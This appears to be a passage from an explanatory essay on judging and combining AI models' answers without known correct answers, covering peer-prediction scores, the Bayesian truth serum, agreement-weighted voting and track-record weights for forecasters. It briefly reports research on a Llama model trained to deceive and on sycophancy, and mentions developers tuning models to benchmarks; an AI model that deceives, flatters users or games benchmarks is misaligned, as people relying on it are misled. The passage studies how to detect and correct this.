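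*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) scores a model by how much its answer helps a separate "expert" model predict another model's answer. The models being scored make no predictions about each other. If seeing model A's answer raises the probability that the expert gives to model B's answer from 20% to 40%, A earns ln 2, or 0.69. In principle, a well-informed model can score highly because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong.

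Qiu and colleagues used these scores to retrain a Llama 3.1 8B model that they had trained to deceive. The model recovered most of its lost truthfulness, even when the expert had only 135 million parameters. This is good evidence that the method can penalise deception, but a shared honest mistake is harder to detect, because an answer that contains a common misconception can also help the expert predict what other models will say.

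*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) trains language models with a related method by Prelec, the Bayesian truth serum. The method rewards accurate predictions of others' answers, and answers that are more common than predicted. According to the paper, the reward for honesty shrinks when everyone already knows how common each answer is, or when people give the same answer for different reasons.

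### Judging models by how they agree

Agreement between models across many questions can provide similar information. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) calculate, for each pair of models, how often one gives a particular answer when the other does. This requires many questions but not knowledge of the correct answers.

If all models beat random guessing and their errors are independent, the surprisingly popular method provably gives the right answer a smaller average lead than majority voting does. Suppose two models are always right and two guess at random on yes/no questions. When both guessers are wrong, the vote is tied. The two good models always agree, so their votes are easy to predict, and the surprisingly popular method picks the guessers' answer. But the proof assumes independent errors, which rules out the shared mistakes that the method was designed to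 correct.

Ai and colleagues also used the pattern of agreement to estimate each model's accuracy and weighted its votes accordingly. They tested this on GPT-4o and three smaller models from 2024. On MMLU, the weighted vote was right 90.4% of the time, compared with 89.3% for a simple majority and 91.0% for the best single model.

They then selected 13,886 questions on which at least two of the four models had chosen the same wrong option. The majority vote was right on 17.2% of these and the weighted vote on 24.8%. At most two models could be right on any of these questions, so the right answer could at best tie. If majority voting broke ties at random and no model outweighed two others, the right answer tied on about 34% of the questions, and the weights picked it in about 72% of those ties. On those assumptions, the weights helped only by breaking ties and didn't let a minority overrule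 a majority.

Methods that treat agreement as a sign of accuracy could even work against a calibrated minority. In the one-sided group of twenty, the sixteen biased members always agree with each other, so such a method would give them more weight and the four calibrated members less.

### Using a record from other questions

A simpler approach is to weight models by their accuracy on similar questions that have already resolved. Ai and colleagues prove that the best weight for a model with accuracy x is ln(x/(1 − x)) when the questions are yes/no and the models' errors are independent. A model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. One 90% model therefore outweighs four 60% models, whose combined weight is 1.62.

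In this group of five, following the best model gives an accuracy of 90%, compared with 79% for a majority vote. But suppose the best model's record doesn't carry over to the unresolved questions, and it is right on only 60% of them, like the others. The weighted group would still follow it and be right 60% of the time, compared with 68% for a majority vote.

A forecaster's record on short-range questions may not predict its accuracy on long-range ones. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) reports that the Good Judgment Project identified its superforecasters in tournaments whose questions looked a few weeks to several months ahead. A model can do well on such questions by finding the latest news, which may be of little use for an event decades away. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) also warns that developers may tune models to a benchmark and that its questions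 may not be representative.

A model's bias can also vary by subject. If its forecasts are slightly too high on geopolitical questions but much too high on technology questions, a correction learned from the geopolitical questions would leave most of the bias in the technology forecasts.

Questions that resolve early can mislead even if they come from the same set as the rest. Suppose 100 questions are about whether various events will happen by 2040, and each event has a probability of 0.3. After five years, ten of the events have happened. The other questions are still open, so every resolved question has the answer "yes". On these ten, a biased model that always forecasts 0.8 has a Brier score of 0.04, while a calibrated model that forecasts 0.3 scores 0.49. Once all 100 questions have resolved, the biased model's expected score is 0.46 and the calibrated model's is 0.21. Weights learned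 after five years would therefore favour the biased model. The organiser can avoid this by learning weights only from questions whose deadlines have passed, including those on which nothing happened.

A reliable record could also improve a self-resolving market. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that an organiser who has some trusted forecasters could put them last. If the four calibrated members of the one-sided group go last and answer 0.5, earlier traders who expect this can profit by moving the forecast towards 0.5, even if they believe the probability is 0.8. But an organiser who trusts the four could use their forecast directly, so the market is worth running only if the other sixteen have information that the four lack.
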